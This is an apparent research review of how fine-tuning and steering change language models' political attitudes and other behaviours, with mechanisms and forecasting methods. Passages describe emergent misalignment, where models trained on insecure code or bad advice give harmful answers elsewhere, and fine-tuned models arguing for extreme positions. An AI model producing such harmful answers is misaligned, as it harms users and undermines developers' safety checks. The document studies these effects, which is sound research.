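The training data don't have to be about policy. Graham and colleagues wrote 100 questions about musical taste and answered them once as a fan of country music and once as a fan of hip-hop, pop and indie. Fine-tuning on the country answers moved GPT-4.1 by an average of −0.22 across the ten categories, and fine-tuning on the other set moved it by +0.15.

However, these answers also express some social attitudes. When asked what to play for children, for example, the country fan recommends songs whose lyrics "aren't filthy". A second pair of datasets, which contrasts a classical-music snob with someone open to all music, is less political, and its results are less consistent. Training on the snobbish answers moved the model right on personal relationships (−0.19) but left on non-Western politics (+0.10) and the environment (+0.08), for an average of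 only −0.03.

Three more datasets imitate commercial uses:

- Sixty-two right-leaning answers about business and finance, on subjects such as portfolio allocation and pricing, moved the average by −0.14.
- The left-leaning answers to the same questions moved it by +0.13.
- Fifty answers in the voice of a human-resources consultant who stresses diversity and inclusion moved it by +0.15.

The finance pair is more convincing because its two versions moved in opposite directions and the balanced version barely moved. The workplace dataset has no right-leaning or balanced counterpart, so we can't tell how much of its +0.15 shift workplace answers would have produced regardless of their slant. It also covers pronouns, pay equity and caregiving, which are already political subjects.

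The form of the training data also seems to matter. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) compared training on liberal and conservative conversations with training on invented documents that presented claims as facts. The conversations shifted the model's answers most on direct political questions and less on more distant ones, but they still affected its behaviour on a separate test of gender bias. The documents, which covered factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis, changed the model's sentiment on those subjects but not its answers to loosely related questions. This suggests that teaching a model to voice opinions causes more spillover than teaching it facts, even if the facts favour one side.

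### A smaller effect on other measures

OpinionsQA, a benchmark of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys, is scored without a judge by comparing the probabilities a model gives to each option with the answers Americans gave. Graham and colleagues subtracted each model's similarity to Republicans from its similarity to Democrats. The difference was 0.05 for the original GPT-4.1, 0.01 after right-leaning training, and 0.07 after left-leaning training.

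Those changes can't be compared directly with the judge's much larger scores, because the two are on different scales. The difference in similarity can't exceed the average distance between the two parties' own answers, which is much less than 1. One of the music models reached 0.076, so the scale must run at least from −0.076 to 0.076. The right-trained model's change of 0.039 is therefore at most about a quarter of the full range, which is modest but not negligible.

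The two similarities are more revealing when we look at them separately:

| Training data | Similarity to Democrats | Similarity to Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.709 | 0.662 |
| Right-leaning | 0.710 | 0.703 |
| Left-leaning | 0.701 | 0.628 |
| Balanced | 0.724 | 0.690 |

The right-trained model came closer to Republicans without moving away from Democrats. The left-trained model became less like both, and its score rose only because it moved further from Republicans than from Democrats. Balanced training made the model more like both parties, possibly because it spread the model's probabilities more evenly over the options. People within any group disagree, so a model that puts all its probability on one option matches no group well. If so, part of the right-trained model's apparent move towards Republicans is a change in how confidently it answers.

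The spillover is also more uneven here than on the judge's ten categories. The left-trained and right-trained models were 0.24 apart on a 2020 survey about guns, compared with 0.14 on economic inequality. But they were within 0.02 of each other on six of the fifteen surveys, including those on race, automation and trust in science. A model has little room to shift where the parties already agree, which might explain the small gap on automation but is less likely to explain the one on race.

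The evidence is weakest for the open model Gemma 3 12B. The judge's average score moved by −0.04 after right-leaning training and +0.09 after left-leaning training, so the partisan shift was about 0.06, a third of the figure for GPT-4.1. Balanced economics data moved the score by −0.06, at least as far right as the right-leaning data did, and even accurate answers about food safety moved it by −0.03. The right-leaning run alone therefore doesn't show that the political slant of the data had any effect.

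A forced choice between a left-coded and a right-coded option separates the Gemma models better. The original model chose the left-coded option 39% of the time, the right-trained model 21%, the balanced model 32% and the left-trained model 46%. Training on the three food-safety datasets also lowered the share, by 2 to 12 percentage points. On the same test, GPT-4.1 chose the left-coded option 23% of the time after right-leaning training, 60% after balanced training and 84% after left-leaning training. That gap is far too wide to be a side effect shared by all three kinds of training.

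### Why balanced data move the model

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on balanced economics answers moved it to the right in all ten categories, by 0.05 on average. Graham and colleagues conclude that balanced data have right-leaning implications relative to the model's starting point. This is plausible, because a left-leaning model that learns to give both sides will move towards the centre.

Their data also suggest that the style of the answers matters. They rewrote every answer in a chatbot's usual friendly tone without changing the content, and the balanced answers then moved the model by only about 0.015. Since the questions and arguments were the same, much of the original shift must have come from the academic style or from something that depends on it. The chatbot tone also weakened the right-leaning answers, from an average of −0.20 to −0.13, and weakened the left-leaning ones less, from +0.19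 to +0.16.

### Extreme answers in both directions

Answers to provocative prompts show the clearest sign of general disturbance. Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts that probe for extreme right-wing views, such as race science, and 85 for extreme left-wing views, such as support for revolutionary violence. A judge scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1.

| Training data | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
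|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Right-leaning, chatbot tone | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Left-leaning, chatbot tone | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Balanced, chatbot tone | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Besides changing the model's politics, the training seems to have weakened the restraint that normally keeps GPT-4.1 from arguing for extreme positions. Training on right-leaning economics nearly tripled the model's score on the left-wing prompts, but that score should have stayed the same or fallen if the training had only made the model more right-wing. The balanced data also raised the score on the right-wing prompts exactly as much as the right-leaning data did.

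Tone also matters a great deal. In the chatbot tone, the right-trained model scored high only on the right-wing prompts and the left-trained model only on the left-wing ones, as coherent spillover predicts. This may be because a model trained on academic prose will make the case for almost any position put to it, whereas a chatbot is more likely to object. The balanced chatbot-tone model's score of 0.22 on right-wing prompts doesn't fit this explanation neatly, so tone can't fully account for the results.

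Many of these prompts are strongly leading, for example stating a bigoted claim as common ground. Graham and colleagues therefore asked eight plain questions as well, such as "What do you think about immigrants?", and sampled 20 answers to each. The original model and the balanced one never gave an extreme answer, and the left-trained model did so about 1% of the time. The right-trained model did so 28% of the time, but only 2% in the chatbot tone. The 28% estimate is imprecise because there were only eight questions, and its 95% interval runs from 7% to 48%.

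The choice of questions helps make this result look much more partisan than the first one. All eight are about ethnic groups, immigrants, transgender people, gay marriage or women in leadership. None is about billionaires, landlords or the police, where an extreme left-wing answer would come more naturally, so the left-trained model had few chances to give one.

### Training that moves answers in no partisan direction

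In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5 32B on about 100 examples each. Each example paired a question about the model's favourite sports team with an answer, which was always a team from a coastal US state in one set and from the American South in the other. He expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern model more conservative, but nearly all of the change in their political answers was disturbance rather than movement in those directions.

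He then asked nine preregistered questions, such as how much the model supported gay marriage on a scale from 0 to 9, and recorded the probability the model gave each digit. The original model put at least 95% of the probability on a single digit for eight of the nine questions. Both trained models spread the probability much more widely, and their answers were sometimes far from the original's. For example, their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, was often 0, while the original gave 5.

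But the two models mostly moved together, and not towards either party. Both became more supportive of the right to bear arms and of abortion. In terms of the earlier split, the shared shift was large and the partisan shift was close to zero.

Terry also asked the models to explain their most surprising ratings. Some explanations justified the rating, but others contradicted it or gave a different number as the intended one. A rating that the model can't justify is poor evidence of a new attitude. In one case, the Southern model rated its support for gay marriage at 1, then called marriage equality a basic human right. The coastal model explained a rating of 9 for abortion with a meaningless sentence about tacos.

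Terry suggests that the models may just have learned to express opinions, which the original usually declines to do, or may have lost some coherence. The format of the data may also explain the result, because each set paired one question with nearly 100 different answers, which trains a model to spread its probability over many options. When the original model puts almost all its probability on a 9, any spreading lowers the average, and on gay marriage that would look like a move to the right.

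The experiment doesn't rule out a political signal in sports preferences. Florida and Georgia are both Southern and coastal, so the two sets may have overlapped. A team name alone also gives much less information about the speaker than the country fan's remarks about music do.

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, tested neutral data more systematically. They fine-tuned four small open models on eight datasets, one political and one neutral for each of four tasks. The neutral datasets included film reviews and summaries of scientific papers. They gave each model the Political Compass Test with ten prompts and several text-generation settings, for about 2,700 tests in all.

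Neutral data changed the scores about as often as political data did. A tally of the results across the four models, four tasks and two axes of the test shows significant changes in 26 of 32 cases after neutral training and 24 of 32 after political training. Depending on the model, between 27% and 60% of individual answers changed. The changes weren't always evenly split between left and right. After training on neutral conversations, 72% of Llama 3's changed answers moved right, and after training on political conversations, 74% moved left.

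These results are a serious reason for caution about any study that compares a fine-tuned model only with its original. They are weaker evidence against coherent spillover, because the political datasets did not consistently favor one side. Training on a mixture of left-wing and right-wing news does not push a model consistently left or right. Kamal and colleagues also forced the models to agree or disagree, and forced answers tend to be unstable.

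### Controls that separate the two

The two explanations make different predictions, and most of them are cheap to test.

| Test | Coherent spillover predicts | General disturbance predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Train on left and right answers to the same questions | Opposite shifts | Similar shifts |
| Train on neutral data of the same length and format | Little or no shift | A shift of similar size |
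| Reverse the wording of a test question | The rating reverses too | The ratings contradict each other |
| Use extreme prompts from both sides | Higher scores on one side | Higher scores on both |
| Ask the model to explain its answer | A reason that fits | Contradictions or nonsense |

The first test is the most important, because the difference between two opposed models cancels any effect that fine-tuning has on both. Graham and colleagues' economics models pass it clearly on GPT-4.1 and less clearly on Gemma, GPT-3.5 passes it on IdeoINST, and Terry's models fail it. Passing doesn't rule out a disturbance, since the economics models still fail the fourth test in the academic tone.

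Neutral data need to match the political data closely. Alpaca was a poor match for IdeoINST because it was far larger and covered all kinds of tasks. Accurate food-safety answers match the economics answers better, since they are also short, factual and written for the same purpose. Fine-tuning on them changed Gemma's politics almost as much as fine-tuning on right-leaning economics answers did.

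None of these studies trained several models on each political dataset from different random starting points. Kamal and colleagues did so for one neutral dataset and found no significant variation among three runs, so disturbance can be repeatable, and averaging over many runs would not remove it. Repeated runs would, however, show whether a result such as Llama-2's 0.20 leftward move on guns after right-leaning immigration training is stable or an accident of one run.

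## Why training on one topic spreads to others

Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics answers that contain nothing about prisons or policing. The right-leaning versions of these answers moved the model to the right on criminal justice, and the left-leaning versions moved it to the left, so something must already have linked the two subjects before fine-tuning. Researchers have proposed four explanations.

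| Explanation | Why other topics move | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared components | Some parts of the network affect answers on every political topic, and fine-tuning changes those parts | Copying the changed parts into the original model shifts every topic |
| Inferred persona | The model learns to write as the kind of speaker who would give the training answers | The shifts match that speaker's views, even if those are a mix of left and right |
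| Ease of learning | A broad change takes less adjustment of the weights than one confined to the topic | The model changes broadly unless something in training prevents it |
| Associations in text | Ideas that often occur together in the text the model learned from also move together | Shifts reach things that only words or habit connect to the topic |

### Neurons that change on every topic

Zhang and colleagues used a five-step search to look for shared components in the four Llama and Qwen models where they had found spillover. They examined the feed-forward layers, which alternate with the attention layers and process each token separately. These layers consist of neurons, units that each output one number per token.

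1. For each of the six topics in IdeoINST, they fine-tuned one copy of the model on right-leaning answers and another on left-leaning ones.
2. They ran both copies on the same questions and answers and recorded every neuron's output at each token of the answers.
3. They scored each neuron by how far its outputs differed between the two copies.
4. For each topic, they kept the 5% of neurons with the highest scores.
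5. They called a neuron *general* if it was in the top 5% for all six topics. They called the rest of each topic's 5% *topic-specific*.

If a_R and a_L are a neuron's outputs in the right and left copies at one token, and T is the number of answer tokens, the score is

D = √( Σ (a_R − a_L)² / T )

For example, differences of 1, −2 and 2 at three tokens give √(9/3), or about 1.7.

About 4.35% of all neurons were general and about 0.65% were topic-specific. So about 87% of the neurons in any one topic's top 5% were also in the top 5% for the other five topics. Six random 5% samples would share almost no neurons.

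The overlap is far too large to be chance, but it may not reflect politics. The score isn't adjusted for how much a neuron's output normally varies. A neuron that ranges from −10 to 10 and shifts by 1, or 5% of its range, outranks one that ranges from −0.1 to 0.1 and shifts by 0.1, or 50% of its range. Neurons with large outputs could therefore reach the top 5% after almost any fine-tuning. Most of the selected neurons were in the last layers, where activations tend to be larger. Dividing each score by the standard deviation of the neuron's normal output would remove this problem.

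The score also ignores direction, because it squares the differences. Suppose a neuron is more active in the right copy than in the left copy on race, but less active on the economy. It still scores highly on both topics and can count as general.

The topic-specific group is broader than its name suggests. Let Nⱼ be the top 5% for topic j and G the set of general neurons. Zhang and colleagues describe topic-specific neurons as unique to individual topics, but their formula is

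Sⱼ = Nⱼ \ G

which means everything in Nⱼ that is not in G. A neuron in the top 5% for race, gender and immigration only is not in G, so it counts as topic-specific for all three. The formula admits any neuron that two, three, four or five topics share. To match the description, it would have to remove from Nⱼ every neuron that appears in any other topic's top 5%.

### What patching the neurons shows

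Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether these neurons affect what a model writes. They recorded the neurons' outputs in a right-trained copy and inserted them into the original model as it wrote, leaving its other neurons alone. GPT-4o-mini then labelled the answers to 100 questions per topic as left (−1) or right (+1). The original models mostly leaned left. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, averaged −0.78 on race and −0.21 on science.

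Patching the general neurons moved answers to the right across the topics. Patching the neurons specific to one topic clearly moved answers on that topic, but moved answers on the others only a little. All four models showed this pattern. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the small movement on other topics comes from overlap between topics in the dataset, but neurons shared by several topics could also cause it.

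This is good evidence that the general neurons influence answers on many political topics, but weaker evidence about spillover. The inserted outputs seem to come from the copy trained on the same topic as the question. For a question about race, for example, they would come from the race-trained copy. If so, the test doesn't show that outputs from an economics-trained copy would change answers on race.

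Patching the general neurons also replaces more outputs, about 20,000 of the 458,752 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 3,000 for one topic's specific neurons. Patching a random 3,000 of the general neurons would make the comparison fairer.

We also don't know whether the general neurons are specific to politics, because Zhang and colleagues compared only left and right copies. Researchers could test this by training one copy on cheerful film reviews and another on gloomy ones, then scoring the neurons in the same way. If the same neurons scored highest, and patching them made the original model gloomier, fine-tuning would be using them for many changes of outlook or style. Freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning does reduce political spillover, so they seem to contribute to it even if they also do other things.

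### A speaker inferred from the answers

Someone who defends free markets in academic prose probably has fairly predictable views on other subjects. A model that learned to write as that person would change its answers on those subjects too, even if the training examples didn't cover them.

Terry cites a case from Betley and colleagues' *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), in which a model trained to give bird names from the 19th century then behaved as if it came from the 19th century in general. An old bird name indicates when the writer lived, even though it contains no information about other subjects.

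Graham and colleagues read their models' answers and concluded that persona explains part of the political spillover. The model they trained on right-leaning economics engaged with race science when a prompt presented it academically, but resisted conspiracy theories. The model they trained on food pseudoscience accepted almost any claim framed as a challenge to the mainstream, whether left-wing or right-wing. It cast doubt on both the accepted history of the gulag and the fact that the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* is a forgery. Distrust of official accounts explains this combination better than a position on the left–right spectrum.

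Their strongest evidence comes from the model trained on the opinions of a classical-music snob. It moved left on the environment but right on personal relationships, and neither 95% interval includes zero. A single shift along a left–right line can't produce both changes. A cultured professor with traditional manners and a concern for nature could plausibly hold both views.

But such a character is easy to invent after seeing the results. Graham and colleagues list relationships as one of the subjects on which this model was left-leaning, although in their scores it moved further right on relationships than on any of the other nine main categories.

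A better check is to prompt the original model with the same voice. When Graham and colleagues put five of the snob's answers into GPT-4.1's prompt, it moved left by 0.17 on the environment but by only 0.01 on relationships. The shifts were further left overall than after fine-tuning, but the one on the environment was again well to the left of the one on relationships. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the original model must already have linked this voice with that mixture of views.

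Other results are harder to explain with a persona. Graham and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 1 on how firmly it pushed back when users described dangerous delusions. The right-trained and left-trained economics models both scored 0.82, while the original model and the balanced economics model scored 0.74. If the first two had scored higher because they learned to write as sceptical academics, the balanced model would probably have scored higher too, since it writes in the same academic style.

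Describing a speaker to a model also has a different effect from giving it sample answers. When Graham and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that it was an economist who emphasised market efficiency, its tone changed a lot, but its politics changed less coherently than with sample answers.

### What changes inside a model when it adopts a viewpoint

Personas can explain spillover only if changing the persona changes many attitudes together. Kozlowski and colleagues provide evidence that it does. In Llama 3.1 8B, a liberal persona aligned "liberal" with "good", and a conservative persona aligned "conservative" with "good".

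They also trained simple word models from scratch on news, podcasts and campaign emails, using liberal text for some and conservative text for others. The liberal and conservative word models differed in similar ways to the two personas in eight language models, with an average correlation of 0.64. So a one-sentence instruction to adopt a liberal or conservative persona gives a model associations much like those it would learn from that side's writing.

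The change extends to what a model appears to treat as true. Kozlowski and colleagues trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones on uncontroversial subjects while the model had no persona, then applied it to disputed claims that liberals tend to endorse. The median probability the probe gave to "true" was 86% without a persona, 98% with a liberal persona and well below 50% with a conservative one.

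These measurements were all made on models that were given instructions, not fine-tuned, so they still need to be repeated on a model fine-tuned on economics answers. If that model's word associations moved toward those of the conservative persona, including associations unrelated to economics, that would be direct evidence for persona inference.

### Emergent misalignment as a parallel

The most demanding tests of the persona explanation come from outside politics. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one kind of harmful example, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A popular explanation is that the model has taken on an evil persona.

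Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activation on each of 822 prompts was from its average activation on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the nearer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation for individual prompts is probably weaker, because the researchers correlated averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the best layer for each model.

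They compared fine-tuning on insecure code with two ways of prompting the original models to be evil:

| Method | Average correlation, four models |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 |
| Instruction to be evil | −0.08 |
| Eight examples of evil answers | +0.43 |

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. However, their averages make the difference between fine-tuned models and models told to be evil look more consistent than it is. Among models told to be evil, the correlation ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in Olmo 3.1 32B it was almost the same with the instruction (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65). An instruction to be evil also applies equally to distant subjects, whereas a persona learned from code might appear mainly in similar contexts. The result is evidence against a complete change of character, but a partial change could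 still produce it.

Their experiment on format is harder to reconcile with the persona explanation. They rewrote medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. If models inferred the speaker's character only from the content, the format should have made little difference. Graham and colleagues' economics answers also caused less spillover when written in a chatbot's friendly tone than in academic prose.

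*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similar sensitivity to response length. A few well-behaved examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but largely because they differed in length from the harmful ones. After matching the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the model misaligned and then aligned again.

The effects of training on different datasets may spread through different shared components. Li and colleagues fitted a misalignment direction in each of several fine-tuned versions of Olmo. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were not (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised the rate to 15.3%. Training on economics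 and training on music could likewise affect political attitudes through different components, even when they shift the same attitudes.

### Why a broad change can be easier to learn

Shared components and personas make a broad change possible, but they don't explain why training produces one when a narrow change would fit the examples just as well. Soligo and colleagues address this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). Li and colleagues summarise the paper as arguing that general misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task, and Graham and colleagues take it as showing that broad, persona-level generalisation is the easier solution for a model.

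A toy model shows how a broad change can be the easier one. Suppose that the lean of a model's answers on a topic is

lean = k·g + s

where g is a weight that every topic shares, s is a weight for that topic alone, and k is the strength of the shared weight's effect. All weights start at 0, and training has to bring the lean on tax to 1. Setting the tax weight s to 1 would do this without affecting any other topic. But gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight in proportion to how much it reduces the error. In this example it ends at

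g = k/(k² + 1),  s = 1/(k² + 1)

This is the smallest overall change that fits the tax examples, and it gives every other topic a lean of k·g, or k²/(k² + 1). If k is 1, the other topics move half as far as tax. If k is 2, they move four-fifths as far, which is about the average that Graham and colleagues found after right-leaning economics training. With k at 2, the squared weight changes add up to 0.2, compared with 1 for the narrow solution.

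Both solutions fit the tax examples perfectly, so training would favour the narrow one only if something else in it penalised movement on other topics. The size of the spillover also depends on k, so this explanation works only if a shared component has a strong effect. Zhang and colleagues' general neurons could be such a component.

In small experiments by Graham and colleagues, neither adding trainable weights nor training for longer made the effects of fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B narrower. They fine-tuned the model on economics by training a small set of added weights. A larger set leaves more room for a solution that changes only the economics answers, but doubling its size increased the average shift on other topics from −0.020 to −0.039 for right-leaning economics, and from +0.060 to +0.087 for left-leaning economics. Training for longer also increased the shifts slightly. This is limited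 evidence, because each result comes from one run and the larger set may also have learned the economics answers more strongly.

### From right-wing economics to right turns

If associations in text cause spillover, some of it should make no political sense. Graham and colleagues tested this with 160 questions about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork, or whether to stir clockwise or counterclockwise. They asked each question 50 times. The table gives the share of answers that were the first option in each pair, for the original GPT-4.1 and the two models trained on academic economics answers.

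| Choice | Original | Right-trained | Left-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right over left | 44.5% | 49.0% | 36.1% |
| Clockwise over counterclockwise | 58.5% | 63.3% | 52.5% |
| Starboard over port | 46.8% | 58.0% | 46.1% |
| East over west | 50.0% | 49.7% | 49.9% |

The chatbot-tone and business versions of the training data gave the same pattern. The right-trained model scored higher than the left-trained model on the first three pairs, and the two models did not differ on the last.

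Persona doesn't easily explain this, because an economist who wants lower corporate taxes has no reason to prefer the starboard side of a ship. The effect more likely spreads through the word "right". Text about politics links free-market arguments with the political right, and ordinary English uses the same word for a direction. Hahm and colleagues saw a similar two-step chain when training on one behaviour brought out another that no document had directly paired with it. East is on the right of most maps but isn't defined by the word, which would explain why the east-west pair didn't move.

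The effect is small. Over all 160 questions, the right-trained model chose the right-hand option 54% of the time and the left-trained model 42%, a gap of 12 points. On forced choices about politics and culture, the same two models were 61 points apart. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the shared word "right" probably explains only a little of the political spillover. In Gemma, answers about literal directions barely changed after any of the fine-tuning, but a judge model scored those answers for political lean instead of counting right turns.

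Terry's sports experiment is a reason not to rely too heavily on associations to explain the spread. Americans associate the South with conservatism and much of the coast with liberalism, but training one model on Southern teams and another on coastal teams didn't make their political attitudes diverge. Persona inference also wrongly predicts a difference here, since a fan of Southern teams is more likely to be conservative.

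### How the explanations fit together

All four explanations can account for most of the evidence, such as right-leaning and left-leaning economics data moving all ten categories in opposite directions. The unusual results are more informative. The classical-music model's mixture of left and right shifts favours a persona over a single left–right component, and the preference for right turns favours associations over a persona. Neither result rules out shared components, because 20,000 neurons could represent many different viewpoints.

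The explanations can also describe successive steps in one process. In human writing, certain opinions go with certain kinds of writer. Components that represent those kinds of writer help a model predict text, because one clue about the writer then helps it predict many later sentences. Fine-tuning on economics answers can reuse these components with a small change to the weights, which shifts every attitude that depends on them.

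Researchers still disagree about whether the shared components mainly represent a left–right position or a kind of speaker. Poland would be a good test case because its main socially conservative party, Law and Justice, also supports generous welfare spending. Researchers could fine-tune a model on arguments for redistribution, written in Polish in the voice of a typical Law and Justice voter, without mentioning the party or any social issue. The model's answers on abortion and same-sex marriage would move left if the components represent a left–right position, but right if they represent a kind of speaker and the model infers the speaker correctly. The researchers would first have to check that the model knows what such voters think, since a model that had learned mainly American patterns would move left in either case.

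## Predicting side effects before a change is made

A developer who could forecast spillover could reject a steering vector or a training set before using it. Steering is easier to forecast because the change is a single vector that the developer already has. Ong and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt to forecast the side effects of steering, but none of the behaviours they studied is a political attitude. Fine-tuning is harder to forecast because the new weights don't exist until training ends, so a forecast has to start from the training data.

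### A table of side effects for 67 behaviours

To check forecasts against the actual effects of steering, Ong and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B and measured 67 behaviours, such as showing empathy, citing sources, writing secure code and refusing risky requests. They steered only with vectors that reliably changed the behaviour each was meant to change, which left 52 in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. They followed five steps for each vector.

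1. They gave the model 96 prompts, 16 from each of six contexts: vague requests, coding, questions about a document, upset users, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. The variety matters because empathy, for example, can't change on a prompt that gives no occasion for it.
2. They generated four answers to each prompt at each of five steering strengths.
3. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
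4. For each prompt and each behaviour, they fitted a straight line to the 20 scores.
5. They averaged the slopes of those lines over the prompts.

If α is the steering strength of an answer, ᾱ the average strength and s the score, the slope for one prompt is

β = Σ (α − ᾱ) s / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

The average slope is one entry in a table with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Ong and colleagues multiply the slope by the difference between the highest and lowest strengths to get the total change in score. If the average score rises steadily from 2.0 at the lowest strength to 2.4 at the highest, the total change is 0.4. Filling the table took about 128,000 answers per model.

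Steering one behaviour had a significant side effect on another in 33% to 50% of the tested pairs, depending on the model, even after a correction for testing thousands of pairs. On average, steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others, and the median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering along random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

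A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in each table. In this pattern, behaviours that make an answer fuller, such as taking initiative and giving examples, rose together while brevity fell. Roughly half of the significant effects barely changed when the researchers removed the pattern, so it explains only some of them.

These scores depend on the judge model. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the two sets of ratings met the team's own standard for agreement on only four of the 15. A second judge model, however, agreed well with the first.

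### Why cosine similarity is a poor forecast

In some pairs of behaviours, such as thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty, one behaviour increased the other, but the other decreased it. These made up 18% to 26% of the pairs with significant effects both ways. They don't look like noise, because when Ong and colleagues split the prompts into random halves, both effects kept their signs in both halves at least 95% of the time.

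Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it gives the same forecast for the effect of changing the first attitude on the second as for the reverse. When those two effects have opposite signs, at least one forecast has the wrong sign.

But this can't be the main reason cosine similarity forecasts so badly. Suppose 26% of the pairs have opposite signs. A perfect symmetric measure would get both signs right on the other 74% and one of the two right on the 26%, or 87% of all signs. Plain cosine similarity is far from perfect, explaining at most 19% of the variation in effects on behaviours left out of the fitting. The best of five variants explained 23%, but which variant was best differed between models, so a developer couldn't choose it without first measuring the side effects.

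One common safety check is to compare a new steering vector with the direction for refusing harmful requests. In these experiments, their similarity did not correlate positively with the vector's effect on refusal, so low similarity did not indicate that a vector was safe.

Other studies also show that nearly perpendicular vectors can have similar effects. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, by steering with vectors for critical roles. These vectors had an absolute cosine similarity below 0.17 with the standard sycophancy vector, yet achieved 68% to 98% of the standard vector's effect. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the angle between two attributes' vectors can also depend on the layer, and that the same pair could be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

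Similarity has predicted side effects better in some narrower tests. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a correlation of 0.60, and steering toward nervousness also had a smaller effect on carelessness, as expected. That experiment tested only this pair and steered only toward nervousness, so it couldn't show whether steering toward carelessness would affect nervousness equally.

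*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) tested emotions in a speech model, fitting each emotion's direction separately on two halves of the speakers. The two anger directions had a similarity of 0.65, but anger's similarity to surprise was almost as high, at 0.60. For sadness, the similarity between the two halves exceeded the similarity to any other emotion by 0.58. The size of this gap distinguished the emotions that steering could produce from those it could not. So there is good reason to test for a side effect when two directions are very similar, but low similarity doesn't justify skipping the test.

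### Following the push through the model

Ong and colleagues' own forecast takes account of what happens after the push. They add the steering vector at one layer and read behaviours from the activation four or five layers later. The layers in between transform the push, so the forecast has three ingredients:

- the steering vector v for the behaviour that the developer wants to change
- a probe r, fitted at the later layer, for the behaviour that might change as a side effect
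- a linear map W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one

The predicted side effect of steering A on B is

(W v_A) · r_B

The map and the probes come from 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers per model, without steering. The forecast also covers behaviours that have no working steering vector, because predicting the effect on a behaviour requires only a probe for it.

In an example with two numbers, let the vectors be A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and let the probes lie along the same axes. Suppose the map sends A to (1, 0.5) and B to (−0.5, 1). Then the forecasts are

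steering A, reading B: (1, 0.5) · (0, 1) = 0.5

steering B, reading A: (−0.5, 1) · (1, 0) = −0.5

Steering A raises B by 0.5, and steering B lowers A by 0.5. The cosine similarity of A and B is 0, which would suggest no side effect either way. The vectors after the map, (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1), are also perpendicular, so comparing them doesn't reveal the side effects either. The asymmetry appears only when we compare one behaviour's transformed vector with the other behaviour's probe.

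### How accurate the forecast is

To test the method, the researchers left out one behaviour at a time, predicted its side effects and compared the predicted ranking with the measured one. The table shows the rank correlations when the left-out behaviour was the one they steered.

| Method | Gemma 4B | Gemma 12B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Vector and probe, no map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
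| Vector, map and probe | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copy the effects of the most similar vector already tested | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The full method's correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.37 when the left-out behaviour was the affected one, and from 0.27 to 0.39 overall. These correlations are modest, but better than those from cosine similarity. The tests cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes detected reliably. Across all 67 behaviours, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.30.

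Copying from a similar vector did better, but a developer can do that only after measuring the side effects of other vectors. A developer who had tested a vector for tax cuts might use the results as a first guess at the side effects of a vector on public spending.

The forecast was more useful for predicting whether a behaviour would rise or fall. Among the largest tenth of its predictions, it got the direction right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases in the three models, while always guessing the more common direction was right only 50% to 58% of the time. However, cosine similarity was right in 66%, 75% and 67% of cases among its own largest tenth, and a matched comparison found no clear difference between the two methods. The forecast has a clearer advantage in ranking side effects, but the largest tenth of its predictions included only 18% to 23% of the largest measured effects.

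The behaviour affected accounted for 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of side effects, while the choice of steering vector accounted for 5% to 15%. Ranking behaviours by how much they had changed under other vectors therefore identified the largest side effects more reliably than the forecast did.

Political attitudes may follow the same rule, since lopsided answers have little room to move. A developer could measure once how easily a model's answers shift on each issue, then use the results to predict the side effects of every new vector. But nobody seems to have tested the rule or such predictions on political attitudes.

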